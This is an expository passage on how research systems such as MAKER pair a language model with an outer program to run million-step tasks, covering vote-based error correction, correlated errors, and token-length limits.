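Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on the running total, but it helped a Gemma 3 model only slightly. The votes all came from the same conversation, which contained the same earlier errors. Votes that share a cause of error are not independent, and adding more votes doesn't remove that cause. MAKER reduces this problem by keeping the requests short. It also discards badly formatted answers, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have made other mistakes.

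The method also requires the correct answer to be the most likely one at every step, so high average accuracy is not enough. If the model usually chose the same wrong move in one position, more votes would make that error more likely.

The language model and the program execute the algorithm together. The model chooses every move and works out every new position, so the program contains no solution to the puzzle. But the program stores the current position, repeats the step the right number of times and removes most of the errors. People also decided in advance what counts as a step, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good way to divide a task into steps by itself. Mohsenvand's system for multiplication, in which a program selects the network's input, splits the work between program and network in a similar way.

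Ordinary text generation also relies on an outer program, which appends each token and runs the network again. But that program is the same for every task, and the model must find the current state in a growing text and detect its own mistakes. The run therefore does not show that a language model can execute a million steps in a single trace. At ten tokens per move, such a trace would take about ten million tokens, so a model with a limit of 256,000 tokens could not write it even if it made no errors.
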